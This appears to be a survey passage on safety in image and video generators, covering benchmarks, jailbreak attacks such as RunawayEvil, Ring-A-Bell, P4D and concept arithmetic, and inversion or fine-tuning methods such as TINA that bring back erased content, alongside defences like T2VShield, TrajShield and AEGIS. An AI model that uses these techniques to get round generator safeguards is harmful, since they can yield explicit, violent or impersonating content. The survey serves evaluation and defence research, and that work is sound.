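Many video generators can also start from an uploaded picture. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where a mostly harmless picture and a mostly harmless instruction combine into something harmful. For example, a picture of two presidential candidates with an instruction to make them hug would produce a video of a meeting that never happened.

The benchmark has 392 pairs of pictures and instructions in ten categories. The team collected the pictures from image datasets, web searches and the first frames of videos. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, which people then edited. When a category needed two people but the available photographs showed only one, the team combined people from separate photographs. GPT-4o scored how unsafe the videos were, and another model scored how well they followed the instructions.

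| Generator | Unsafety (lower is safer) | Quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |

Gen-3 Turbo had the best safety score and the worst quality score. Ma and colleagues found that it struggled even with a request for a person dancing, so it probably scored well on safety partly because it couldn't generate what was requested. Poor ability doesn't explain all the differences in safety, since Kling scored better than I2VGen-XL on both safety and quality. Kling and Gen-3 Turbo, the two commercial services, also refused some requests.

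Jailbreaking the instructions, by translating them into Chinese or disguising them with Ring-A-Bell, an attack originally aimed at erased concepts, often made the videos less harmful. For self-harm, a text filter caught 35% of the original instructions but only 9% of the Chinese ones and 13% of the disguised ones. Yet CogVideoX's unsafety score fell from 70.8 to 32.0 with the Chinese instructions and 40.5 with the disguised ones. The model had trouble following the altered text, and its quality score fell too. Testing only the finished videos would have made the attack seem harmless, but a better generator could follow the same text. These generators date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably offer less of this accidental protection.

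Filters that checked only the text or only the picture missed about 80% of the pairs in seven of the ten categories. A filter has to consider the two together because a picture of a hand near a knife can become a video of someone chopping vegetables or causing an injury, depending on the text.

An attacker can also alter the picture and the text together. *RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary photographs with harmless captions. A program chooses a strategy, edits the photograph, writes a matching prompt, and adjusts both after seeing the resulting video. On four image-to-video models, it succeeded 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the AI judge. Three attacks designed for image generators reached at most 47%. On two of the models, altering only the text succeeded about 51% of the time, altering only the picture 48%, altering both without coordinating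 them 80%, and coordinating them 87%.

These rates are weak evidence of how well commercial safeguards work. The experiments used open-weight models, although the abstract describes the targets as commercial. Chen and colleagues list two of the same model families, Wan and CogVideoX, as having no built-in prompt or output filter, so an attacker has little reason to disguise a request to them. Some of the published example prompts also mention a bomb or a hidden weapon outright, which a prompt filter would probably catch.

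### Defences and their costs

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine existing defences on CogVideoX, using 280 jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench and 300 harmless prompts. The table shows seven of these defences. The last column gives the Fréchet video distance, computed on the harmless prompts. It measures how far the statistics of generated videos are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

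| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Distance from real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 474.6 |
| Keyword filter | 44.1% | 473.5 |
| Splitting sensitive words with symbols | 47.3% | 482.3 |
| Image classifier on 10 frames | 54.9% | 485.2 |
| Text description of the video, then a classifier | 53.9% | 476.1 |
| GPT-4o review of one frame per second | 47.2% | 473.2 |
| Training the model to show a warning instead | 0.0% | 1,268.0 |
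| Training the model to forget harmful content | 0.1% | 1,469.5 |

Checking 10 frames with a small classifier stopped almost no attacks. The team thinks this is because harmful moments are brief, but the classifier may also have failed to recognise harm in frames it did see. Retraining the generator stopped nearly every attack, but its videos of harmless subjects no longer matched their prompts well. The team retrained it on only 300 harmless and 300 harmful examples, which may explain some of this loss. The harmful examples came mostly from the same benchmark as the test, so the near-zero attack success rates may not hold for new attacks.

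T2VShield works without modifying the generator. A multimodal language model infers the intent behind the prompt, identifies the risky parts, rewrites them and checks the new version, drawing on a library of 143 harmless and 717 harmful examples. After generation, a detector examines the video in slices of several lengths to catch both brief flashes of harmful content and harmful events spread over the whole clip. Liang and colleagues report that this reduced attack success on Sora, Kling and Pika by an average of 33%, to no more than 15%. Every request, including harmless ones, requires several extra calls to a large model.

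TrajShield also works on the prompt, but it tries to predict the video. A language model separates the fixed parts of the scene, such as the people, place and style, from the action, which it divides into a beginning, a middle and an end. It fills in any stage that the prompt leaves out. It then rates each stage from 0 to 1 on whether the moment is harmful, whether the change from the previous stage is an escalation, and whether the story is heading towards harm. The stage's risk is the highest of the three:

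r = max(content, transition, outlook)

Suppose the middle of the parking-lot argument scores 0.2 for content, 0.4 for transition and 0.8 for outlook. Its risk is then 0.8, even though no one has thrown a punch yet. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the program rewrites the action from that stage on and leaves everything before it unchanged. It might turn the fight into a verbal standoff.

On six commercial services, between 51% and 91% of the plain benchmark prompts produced unsafe video without TrajShield, and between 16% and 21% did with it. Human raters agreed closely with the AI judge on the three services where Zou and colleagues compared them. When a language model rewrote the prompts to be safe without predicting the action, 52% still produced unsafe video on Sora 2 and 31% on Pixverse. With TrajShield, four established attacks, including SceneSplit, succeeded between 6% and 21% of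 the time, though none had been adapted to get around it.

Harmless videos kept nearly the same quality scores, but that test used descriptions of everyday activities, so it doesn't measure the effect on a film-maker who wants an ordinary fight scene and gets a verbal argument instead. The share of gory requests that got through TrajShield on Kling ranged from 16% to 42%, depending on the language model it used.

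Few independent groups have tested these defences. Jiayang Liu is a co-author of T2V-OptJail, TempQ-Jail, *Between Safe Boundaries* and T2VShield, and Zonghao Ying is a co-author of VEIL, *Two Frames Matter* and TrajShield. These two researchers therefore helped build many of the attacks and both defences, which gives them a good understanding of the weaknesses but makes replication by others more valuable.

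Among commercial services, Chen and colleagues list Pixverse and Seedance as filtering both prompts and finished videos, and Hailuo and Kling as filtering only finished videos. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in 2025, it described checks on prompts, multiple frames of the output and transcripts of the generated speech. Checking transcripts can catch a threat or a slur that no frame shows, but transcripts leave out most other sounds, such as a scream or a gunshot.

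## Concept erasure and recovery through text inputs

Concept erasure matters most for downloadable models, because users can switch off their separate safety filters. A developer could instead train a new model on filtered pictures, but this takes a lot of computing and only partly works. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit pictures took 150,000 hours of processor time. The model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts from the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023).

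### Three ways to erase a concept

Gandikota and colleagues proposed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which retrains a finished model and needs only the concept's name. The program keeps one copy of the denoising network frozen and trains a second copy. The second copy draws a half-finished picture of the concept, and the frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, with and without the name. Training then moves the second copy's prediction for the name to a new target:

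target = promptless − η × (prompted − promptless)

The number η sets the strength. If the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The concept's name now lowers the prediction by 0.6 instead of raising it by that amount, which steers the picture away from the concept.

The effect of ESD depends on which layers the developer retrains. Cross-attention layers bring the prompt's vectors into the network, while the other layers work on the picture. Retraining only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and barely affected other artists' styles. Retraining the other layers (ESD-u) also removed parts of his style from images in many other artists' styles. The team preferred ESD-u for nudity because a prompt can produce nude images without mentioning nudity. They wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented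 even if a user has access to model weights".

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training at all. As Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe it, the editor lists the text vectors to erase (set E), a replacement output v* for each, and the vectors to preserve (set P). A cross-attention layer multiplies each text vector c by a matrix W, and the method looks for the W that minimises

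Σ_E ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly:

W = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P W_old ccᵀ) (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. v* is the layer's output for an empty prompt when erasing nudity, and it can be the output for the word "art" when erasing an artist's name.

Erasing 100 artists at once barely changed general image quality, but erasing 500 made it much worse. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the still-image counterpart of the Fréchet video distance, rose from 14.5 to 72.4.

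Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the weights alone and steers each generation as it runs. At every step the program also predicts the noise for a description of unwanted content. Where the prompt is heading towards that content, it subtracts a safety term from the guidance:

guided prediction = promptless + w × (prompted − promptless − safety term)

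With the same predictions of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, a guidance scale of 7.5 and an invented safety term of 0.5, SLD lowers the result from 4.7 to 0.95. SLD comes in four strengths, from Weak to Max. A negative prompt is a simpler method that replaces the prediction made without a prompt with the prediction for the unwanted concept. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that both methods exist only in the code that runs the model, so anyone with a downloaded copy can delete them.

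### Concept Inversion

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested whether erased concepts were really gone. Their attacker has the erased model's weights and a few pictures of the concept from an image search, but may not change the weights. The attack adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and searches for the vector v that minimises the average of

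‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, v)‖²

This is the model's original training objective, except that it updates only the word's vector. If some vector makes the frozen network good at removing noise from pictures of a chain saw, a prompt with that vector should produce chain saws. The plain version failed against negative prompts and SLD, so the team adapted the objective to cancel the steering these methods apply.

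The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognised the erased concept, first when the prompt used its ordinary name and then when it used the learned vector. The objects were ten easily recognised classes, and the celebrities were Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

| Erasure method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned vector | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
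| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| SLD (Medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Average object recognition across the seven methods rose from 9.89% to 57.94%. For celebrities, the text reports a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, though the figures in the table average 65.6%. Fifty people rated how closely pictures matched an artist's style on a five-point scale, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

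Pham and colleagues slightly overstated their results in concluding that their attack fully circumvents all seven methods. With Forget-Me-Not, recognition of chain saws, churches and English springer spaniels stayed at or near zero under the attack. The team found that models that resisted the attack sometimes drew unrelated subjects badly too, so some of the attack's failures may reflect a damaged model. SLD-Max was the hardest version of SLD to defeat, but it can alter the entire image.

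The learned vector could be teaching the model the concept anew, so the team ran two controls. Inversion worked on Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear many times in the public image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, but much worse on Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who appear rarely or not at all. The team also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros, and inversion reproduced zeros less well on that model. Both results suggest that inversion relies on what the model learned in training, but the team presented only sample images without numbers, so they don't show how much a vector can teach.

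Concept Inversion is more useful as a test than as a practical attack. Someone who has the model's weights can usually retrain it on pictures of the concept, which the team calls the trivial approach. If a hosted service accepts only typed text, an attacker can't enter the vector that Concept Inversion learns.

### Finding words that bring a concept back

Three attacks from the same year look for typeable text instead. They differ mainly in what the attacker must have.

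*Prompting4Debugging* (2023), or P4D, needs the weights of both the protected model and an unprotected one. It searches for a prompt p′ that makes the protected network predict the same noise as the unprotected one predicts for a prohibited prompt p:

‖ε̂_unprotected(xₜ, t, p) − ε̂_protected(xₜ, t, p′)‖²

About half of the I2P prompts that the safeguards had originally handled became problematic after this search.

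*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduces UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses a prohibited picture instead of an unprotected model as its guide. A diffusion model removes noise from a picture more accurately when the prompt describes that picture, so its errors show which prompts it associates with the picture. The attack minimises the same error as Concept Inversion, but it uses real word fragments, adding three to five in front of the original prompt. The attack took about 26 minutes per prompt, compared with 35 for P4D.

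Ring-A-Bell can be run offline with a public text encoder, and needs neither the original diffusion model nor the erased one. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a violent and a peaceful version of one scene, and averaged the differences between their embeddings. The attack adds a multiple of this average to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, then searches for a string whose embedding is close to the sum.

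The next table compares the three on nudity against ESD.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Success without attack | Success with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Weights of the erased model and of an unprotected one | 20.4% | 69.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights of the erased model and a prohibited picture | 20.4% | 76.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | A public text encoder | 12.6% | 35.8% |

The first two rows use the same 142 I2P prompts, and their baseline comes from a later test in *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Ring-A-Bell's row uses 95 I2P prompts with one attempt each. Its success rate rose to 55.8% when only one of three versions of a prompt had to succeed.

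When Li and colleagues reran the attacks against ESD, P4D succeeded 87.9% of the time, UnlearnDiffAtk 73.2% and Ring-A-Bell 69.7%. The ranking of these attacks is unsettled, so a developer should test against all three.

Some of Ring-A-Bell's gain comes from its prompts being more explicit than the originals. Even on unprotected Stable Diffusion, where nothing had been erased, they raised the nudity rate from 52.6% to 93.7%. The rate was almost as high on SLD-Medium, at 91.6%, but only 42.1% on SLD-Max and 35.8% on ESD. Adding Stable Diffusion's safety checker to ESD cut the attack's success to 9.5%.

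Ring-A-Bell's strings also do badly against prompt filters. Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video company Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all of the nudity prompts until Hsu and colleagues changed the sensitive words. In a later study, a text classifier caught all of the explicit strings. The attack is more dangerous to an erased model that has no prompt filter.

Erasure methods varied widely in how well they suppressed artistic styles. Zhang and colleagues found that a model edited with UCE still drew recognisable Van Gogh pictures for 62% of prompts without an attack and 94% under UnlearnDiffAtk. With ESD, the figures were 2% and 32%.

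### Adding and subtracting prompts

Some services let a user combine several prompts, each with a positive or negative weight, and the program adds up their guidance. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024) showed in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* how to use this feature to rebuild an erased concept from prompts that the erasure hardly affected.

Their example erases zebras. Let g be the push that a prompt gives to the prediction. In an unmodified model these pushes roughly add up, so the push for a cake in the shape of a zebra, minus the push for a cake, is close to the push for a zebra. Erasure changes g most at the word "zebra" itself, and the researchers assume that the change fades with distance in embedding space:

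g(c) = λ(c) × replacement + (1 − λ(c)) × original

Here λ is near 1 at the erased concept and falls towards 0 further away. As an invented example, suppose the original push is 1.0 for the zebra, 0.5 for a plain cake and 1.5 for a zebra-shaped cake, and the replacement is 0. If λ is 0.1 for the zebra-shaped cake and 0 for the plain cake, subtracting the plain cake's push leaves the attacker with 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.85, which is 85% of the push that the erasure was supposed to remove.

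The method needs only a service that accepts weighted prompts, a feature Midjourney and Stability AI have documented. It requires no search and no access to the model's weights. Petsiuk and Saenko report that their attacks significantly increased how often models drew concepts that had been erased from them, including objects and nudity. They also argue that making a model robust to small changes around the forbidden prompt won't stop the attack, because the attack's prompts lie far from the forbidden one.

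### Training the erasure against attacks

Newer methods use attacks as part of erasing a concept. RECE (2024) repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's, each time finding the vectors that would still bring the concept back and erasing those too. AdvUnlearn (2024) replaces the concept's name in the training objective with an adversarial prompt found during training. STEREO (2025) first collects a set of strong attack prompts, then erases the concept in a single pass.

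Li and colleagues, who introduced AEGIS in 2026, found that using ESD to erase "nudity" changed the model's predictions a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". AEGIS therefore searches for a vector near the centre of these related meanings and steers the model away from it, while also training against adversarial prompts. To preserve the model's other outputs, it penalises distance from the original weights and adjusts that penalty when it conflicts with the erasure.

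The table gives the team's results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP similarity measures how well pictures match their prompts.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID (lower is better) | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 | 0.311 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% | 17.1 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 | 0.302 |
| RECE | 87.3% | 72.5% | 13.4% | 17.6 | 0.294 |
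| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.3 | 0.290 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 | 0.287 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 | 0.303 |

SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most for the concept, resisted attacks well but doubled the FID. STEREO also resisted attacks, but its images matched their prompts less closely. AEGIS did best against all three attacks with a small loss in quality. Most of its advantage comes from the new target, since removing that target raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 8.5% to 52.1%.

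This ranking is provisional. Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network to compare them on equal terms, but AdvUnlearn's developers had found that their method works better on the text encoder, so its results here probably understate how well it works. The comparison leaves out Concept Inversion and Concept Arithmetics. Average quality scores can hide damage to subjects close to the erased one, such as swimwear. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, P4D still succeeded against AEGIS 35.9% of the time, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 26.8% of the time.

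Most of this work concerns Stable Diffusion versions from 2022. Kumar and colleagues erased concepts from newer open models with BLOCK, which replaces one narrow layer between the text encoder and the generator. The replacement imitates the old layer but splits its signal into separate features, so the developer can redirect the features for one concept to the output for an empty prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 58.1% with no erasure to 43.4% with UCE and 25.2% with BLOCK. P4D's fell from 67.3% to 41.2% with UCE and 35.6% with BLOCK.

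BLOCK also removes concepts incompletely. Even with no attack, about 30% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images still showed the erased style after the edit, compared with 62% before. The paper describes the change as permanent even for someone who holds the weights. That seems doubtful when the original model is public, because that person could copy the old layer back.

### Does erasure work as a hidden filter?

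Pham and colleagues suspected that all seven methods were filtering inputs, so that the erased model maps the forbidden name to something else but can still draw the concept. They found that a vector learned on a model with Van Gogh erased also produced his style in the original Stable Diffusion, which suggests that the two networks still share much of their representation of it.

Their own attack can't show that the erased model still has the visual knowledge, because a learned vector contains hundreds of numbers and could carry some information about how the concept looks. The word-based attacks are better evidence. Five word fragments from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 carry at most 78 bits, about as much as ten characters of plain text, which is far too little to describe a person's body or a painter's brushwork. Ring-A-Bell never examines the erased model. When these attacks succeed,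 the visual knowledge must have come from the model.

The filter comparison fits UCE and ESD-x almost literally, since they alter only the layers that take in the text, but it fits ESD-u less well. ESD-u changes the layers that process the image and weakens a concept even in prompts that don't name it, yet the learned vectors still recovered objects from ESD-u models 60.1% of the time. Petsiuk and Saenko describe a change that is strongest at the erased words and fades with distance from them, which explains both results better than an on-off filter does. It also explains why training against nearby prompts helps.

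Some methods go further than filtering. For erased churches, Scissorhands held the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk to 6% and of Ring-A-Bell to 0%, but its FID rose from 16.7 to 68.0, so it removed much more than churches. AEGIS resists attacks nearly as well with far less loss of image quality. But resistance to text attacks doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because an attacker can also try to recover a concept without text.

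## Recovering erased concepts without text

When a prompt names an erased concept, the model draws something else. That shows little about what the edit removed, because generators draw a coherent picture even from gibberish. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two possible effects of an edit. In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt no longer steers it there. In destruction, the model is unlikely to draw the concept however the generation starts, and a prompt for it produces the nearest thing the model can still draw.

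### Testing with pictures and noise

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE, RECE, STEREO and two blunter methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so that pictures of the concept become less likely. The task-vector method first trains the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. With every method, prompts that named the concept produced it at most 4.4% of the time.

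The team then tried to bring the concept back in four ways:

- They searched for text inputs, using UnlearnDiffAtk and a learned vector like the one in Concept Inversion.
- They masked part of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill in the gap.
- They had the original model start a picture of the concept, stopped it after 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and had the edited model finish it.
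- They added extra noise after each denoising step, so that a generation steered away from the concept might drift back to it.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in three of these tests. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the edited model was asked to draw.

| Method | Learned vector | Picture begun with 5 steps | Picture begun with 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
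|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Methods that better resisted recovery of the erased concept tended to do more damage to the model's other abilities. UCE kept 75.0% accuracy on unrelated concepts but showed the erased one 71.2% of the time after text inversion. Gradient ascent reduced that rate to 0.6% but kept only 52.2% accuracy on unrelated concepts. The trade-off isn't exact, since task vectors resisted the learned vector as well as STEREO did and kept more of the model's other abilities. The comparison also leaves out AEGIS, which resisted text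 attacks with little loss of image quality in its developers' tests.

STEREO resisted both text searches, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it only 3.7% of the time. But when STEREO's model finished pictures that the original model had begun, the success rate rose from 3.2% when the original model ran the first 5 steps to 21.2% when it ran the first 10. Some of that rise must come from the original model, which had already determined much of the layout. STEREO's model still had to supply the details, though, and gradient ascent's model seldom did so from the same start.

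The inpainting results are harder to interpret. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the pictures filled in by edited models, compared with 78% for the original model, but it examined the whole picture, including the unmasked part. The team also measured CLIP similarity inside the mask alone. On that measure STEREO scored lowest and ESD-u scored below gradient ascent, so inpainting doesn't sort the methods into the same two groups as the other tests. The model edited with task vectors, which resisted learned vectors well, still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

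The noise test is the easiest because it needs no search and no picture. A standard sampler that adds some randomness at each step brought back ESD-x's erased concepts 20.4% of the time, and stronger noise raised this to 30.7%. Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times and kept the picture closest to the concept, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In at least one case, extra noise recovered an erased concept, a church, that both text searches had failed to recover.

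They also found that as the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one replacement, while ESD's replacements were more varied, like pictures made without a prompt. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, but it is weak evidence on its own because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. UCE does so by design when a developer maps an artist's name to "art".

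### Finding starting noise with an empty prompt

Lu and colleagues' tests relied on hints or luck. An attacker can instead search for the starting noise that leads to a particular picture. Some samplers add no randomness after drawing the starting noise, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. Inversion runs such a sampler backwards, from a finished picture to its starting noise.

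Each backward step has to satisfy

xₜ = A · xₜ₋₁ + B · ε̂(xₜ, t)

where A and B are known numbers for that step and ε̂ is the network's noise prediction. The difficulty is that xₜ appears on both sides. Ordinary inversion avoids this by predicting the noise from xₜ₋₁ instead, which introduces a small error. As an invented example, let A be 0.9, B be 0.5, xₜ₋₁ be 1 and the prediction be 0.4 times its input. Ordinary inversion gives 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.1, but the value that satisfies the equation is 1.125. Such errors accumulate over 50 steps, and they are worse without a prompt to guide the predictions.

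*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) removes most of the error by adjusting xₜ at each step until the two sides nearly agree. The attack uses an empty prompt throughout, so it bypasses whatever the erasure did to the model's handling of text. It takes a picture of the erased concept, finds starting noise for it in the erased model, and generates from that noise with the same model. The attack succeeds if a classifier recognises the concept in the result.

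TINA succeeded on 71% to 98% of nudity targets across eight erasure methods. It recovered the tench, a freshwater fish, 78% of the time from a model edited with Scissorhands, while no text-based attack exceeded 6%. It did worst on Van Gogh's style after erasure with STEREO, at 44%. The failed images kept the composition of the target but lost the brushwork and colours.

Xiang and colleagues concluded that current methods hide a concept without removing the visual knowledge behind it. But their evidence has a serious weakness, because a precise enough inversion might store the whole picture in the starting noise and rebuild it with a model that has learned nothing about the subject. Stable Diffusion's starting noise contains 16,384 numbers, as many as its compressed version of the finished picture. The word-based attacks don't have this problem, because word fragments hold too little information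 to store a picture.

### Measuring how likely the noise is

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had already considered this objection in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. They argue that an erased model shouldn't have *likely* starting noise that produces a good picture of the concept. If only very unlikely noise works, the model would almost never draw the concept by chance. They inverted pictures of six concepts in models edited with nine methods. Unlike TINA, they used each picture's caption as the prompt.

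The generator draws its noise from a standard normal distribution, where a vector's likelihood depends only on its length. For 16,384 numbers z, the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for likelier vectors, is

15,056 + ‖z‖² / 2

A typical draw has a length of about 128, which gives about 23,250, and most draws fall within a couple of hundred of that. A vector of zeros has the best possible score, 15,056, but produces poor pictures, since the network never saw such input in training. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore compared scores with those of ordinary draws and computed

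relative distance = (distance from ordinary draws for erased pictures) / (distance from ordinary draws for everyday photographs)

A value near 1 means the erased concept's noise is about as plausible as that of any other picture. The illustration of successful erasure had a value of 43, but the highest value in the experiments was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one, and the rebuilt pictures were close copies of the originals.

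To check that inversion can't fit just anything, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The shuffled picture needed less likely noise, with a score of 23,890 compared with 23,050 for the intact church, and the model rebuilt it much less accurately. This answers part of the objection, but the test used only one picture. Its shuffled patches also look like nothing in the training data, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a natural-looking picture of something the model had never learned. And because the likelihood depends only on the noise's length, it can't detect a picture hidden in noise of the right length.

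They also found at least ten distinct starting noises for each of five pictures per concept, so a developer who blocked one would leave many others usable. But this result also supports the objection, since a method that finds so many starting noises for one picture may be able to find one for almost any picture.

### The missing control

Running the same attack on a model that never learned the concept would directly test whether a recovered image shows leftover knowledge. *TINA* includes no such test. The researchers also tried the attack on PixArt, an open model with a different architecture, and found that it couldn't draw a tench even before any erasure. A tench "recovered" from PixArt couldn't have been evidence of leftover knowledge, but they switched to parachutes instead of trying to recover one.

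The follow-up paper, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes a control in which TINA is run on an untrained network with random weights. TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style 60% of the time and Taylor Swift's face 88% of the time. The Van Gogh rate is higher than the 44% TINA had achieved on STEREO's model, so the original style results are very weak evidence of what erasure leaves behind.

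The likely reason is simple. If the network's noise predictions are close to zero, each backward step merely shrinks the picture, and generation enlarges it again. Xiang and colleagues did find that the grid's values failed to grow towards the size of random noise. TINA+ therefore adds a check on size. For a grid of D numbers, the expected squared length at step t is

mₜ = aₜ · ‖x₀‖² + (1 − aₜ) · D

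where aₜ is the same number as in the training formula. The program penalises any step at which the grid's squared length falls far below mₜ. It also starts from a slightly noised copy of the picture, because the first few backward steps are unreliable. The table shows what changed.

| Model and target | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 76.1% | 82.4% | 86.4% |
| STEREO, nudity | 25.4% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
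| ESD, Van Gogh | 32% | 70% | 60% |
| STEREO, Van Gogh | 0% | 44% | 46% |
| ESD, tench | 46% | 70% | 64% |
| STEREO, tench | 2% | 72% | 66% |
| Untrained network, Van Gogh | – | 60% | 0% |
| Untrained network, Taylor Swift | – | 88% | 0% |

TINA+ is an improvement because it no longer finds concepts in a network that contains none. It still succeeded against every erasure method tested. Against STEREO, it recovered the faces of Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert 94%, 46% and 64% of the time, while five text-based attacks never succeeded.

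An untrained network is still a weak control, because it has learned nothing about pictures, whereas an erased model remains good at removing noise from pictures in general. Any well-trained network would probably pass the size check on most natural pictures, whether or not it had learned their subject. Only a model trained on everything except the concept could show how much of the success comes from general skill. Xiang and colleagues did not test one, so their results are compatible with leftover knowledge but don't prove it.

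This kind of inversion has little use as a practical attack because it requires the model's weights and a picture of the forbidden content, and it returns a near copy of that picture. Changes to an erased model's weights are a greater concern because they can restore a concept for any new prompt.

### Concepts that return after harmless training

People often train a downloaded model further, for example on their own products or a preferred style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether such training brings back erased concepts. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then trained the edited models on random pictures of the same general type that didn't include the erased concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities from a model, for instance, they trained it on pictures of other celebrities.

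Each cell shows the share of pictures in which an automated check found the erased content, before and after the extra training. "Unsafe content" means self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. MACE combines a formula-based edit like UCE's with some retraining, SDD resembles ESD, and EraseDiff retrains the model.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
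| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

For ESD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, the extra training undid most of the erasure. In some cases the extra training changed little only because the erasure had barely worked, as with SalUn on objects and UCE on unsafe content. The effect was smaller for Iron Man, the one copyrighted character in the test, who appeared in at most 37% of pictures after the extra training with any erasure method.

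Very little further training can bring back erased concepts. In a test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, some came back after 20 training steps on 250 pictures. Some models also drew an erased object when the prompt asked for a permitted one, such as a car instead of an aeroplane. A company that trained a "safe" model further on harmless pictures could therefore bring back prohibited content without noticing, unless it repeated the original safety tests.

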